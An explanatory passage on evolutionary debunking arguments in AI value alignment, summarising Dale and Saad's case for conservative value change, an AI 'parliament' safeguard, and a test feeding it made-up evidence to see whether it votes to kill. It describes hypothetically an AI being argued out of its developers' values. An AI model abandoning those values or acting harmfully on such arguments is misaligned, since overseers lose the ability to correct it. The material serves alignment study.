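Evolutionary debunking also matters to people who choose an AI's values. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) argue that developers can't avoid debunking arguments by choosing a different kind of goal.

| What the AI should follow | Example | How a debunking argument could matter |
|---|---|---|
| People's preferences | Do what humans want | People may want the AI to take such arguments into account |
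| The result of a procedure | Obey a fair referendum | It could discredit prejudices about who may take part |
| A particular moral goal | Benefit all sentient beings | It could weaken or strengthen the case for the goal |
| A description of the right goal | Do whatever the true moral theory requires | Choosing this description is itself a value judgement |

On the most ambitious debunking argument, all human values are hopelessly mistaken. If that were true, developers would have no trustworthy goal to give an AI, because even the decision to tell it to find the right values would rest on mistaken ones. Dale and Saad think such sweeping arguments are less plausible than narrower ones against particular values, such as favouring one's own species.

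Giving up evaluative realism might not remove the problem. Suppose a woman thinks wasting food is always wrong, but would drop this belief if she knew how it had evolved. If value depends on people's considered attitudes, as Street thinks, her belief is mistaken, and the evidence about evolution helps show this.

An AI might also come across a debunking argument after training and change its values as a result. Hiding such arguments from it would probably fail, since a capable system could find them on the internet or work them out itself. Training it to accept them all would be worse, because an AI that learned to distrust racism for its tribal origins might go on to reject friendship for the same reason. It might also reject the values its developers gave it, because the developers were not reliable judges of moral truth when they chose them.

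Whether an AI cares that its goal has no justification depends on what moves it. A paperclip maximiser wouldn't care, but an agent that wanted to do whatever is right would. Such an agent is attractive because it is open to reasons, but that openness also makes it easier for a bad argument to mislead it.

Dale and Saad conclude that developers should prefer an AI that changes its values too little to one that changes them too much, as long as people can correct it later. Accepting a bad debunking argument could make a safe AI dangerous, and this risk isn't offset by any chance that a good one would make a dangerous AI safe. They suggest a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. If each of three members had a 10 per cent chance of falling for a bad argument, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that all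 three would fall for it would be 1 in 1,000 (0.1³). But their example uses three versions of the same language model, which would probably share many weaknesses, so the real chance could be much closer to 1 in 10.

One proposed test of the parliament is to give it made-up evidence that people think early death is bad only because of how they evolved. The members would then vote on whether to kill an imaginary person in return for a slightly larger budget. The parliament would fail the test if they all voted to kill.

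Most people would agree with that verdict, but it assumes that killing the person is wrong even after the members have seen evidence meant to debunk one of the main reasons for thinking so. Dale and Saad can defend the test as cautious, since nobody can undo a killing, while a parliament that wrongly refuses can vote again later. But the irreversible mistake is worse only if death is bad for the person who dies.
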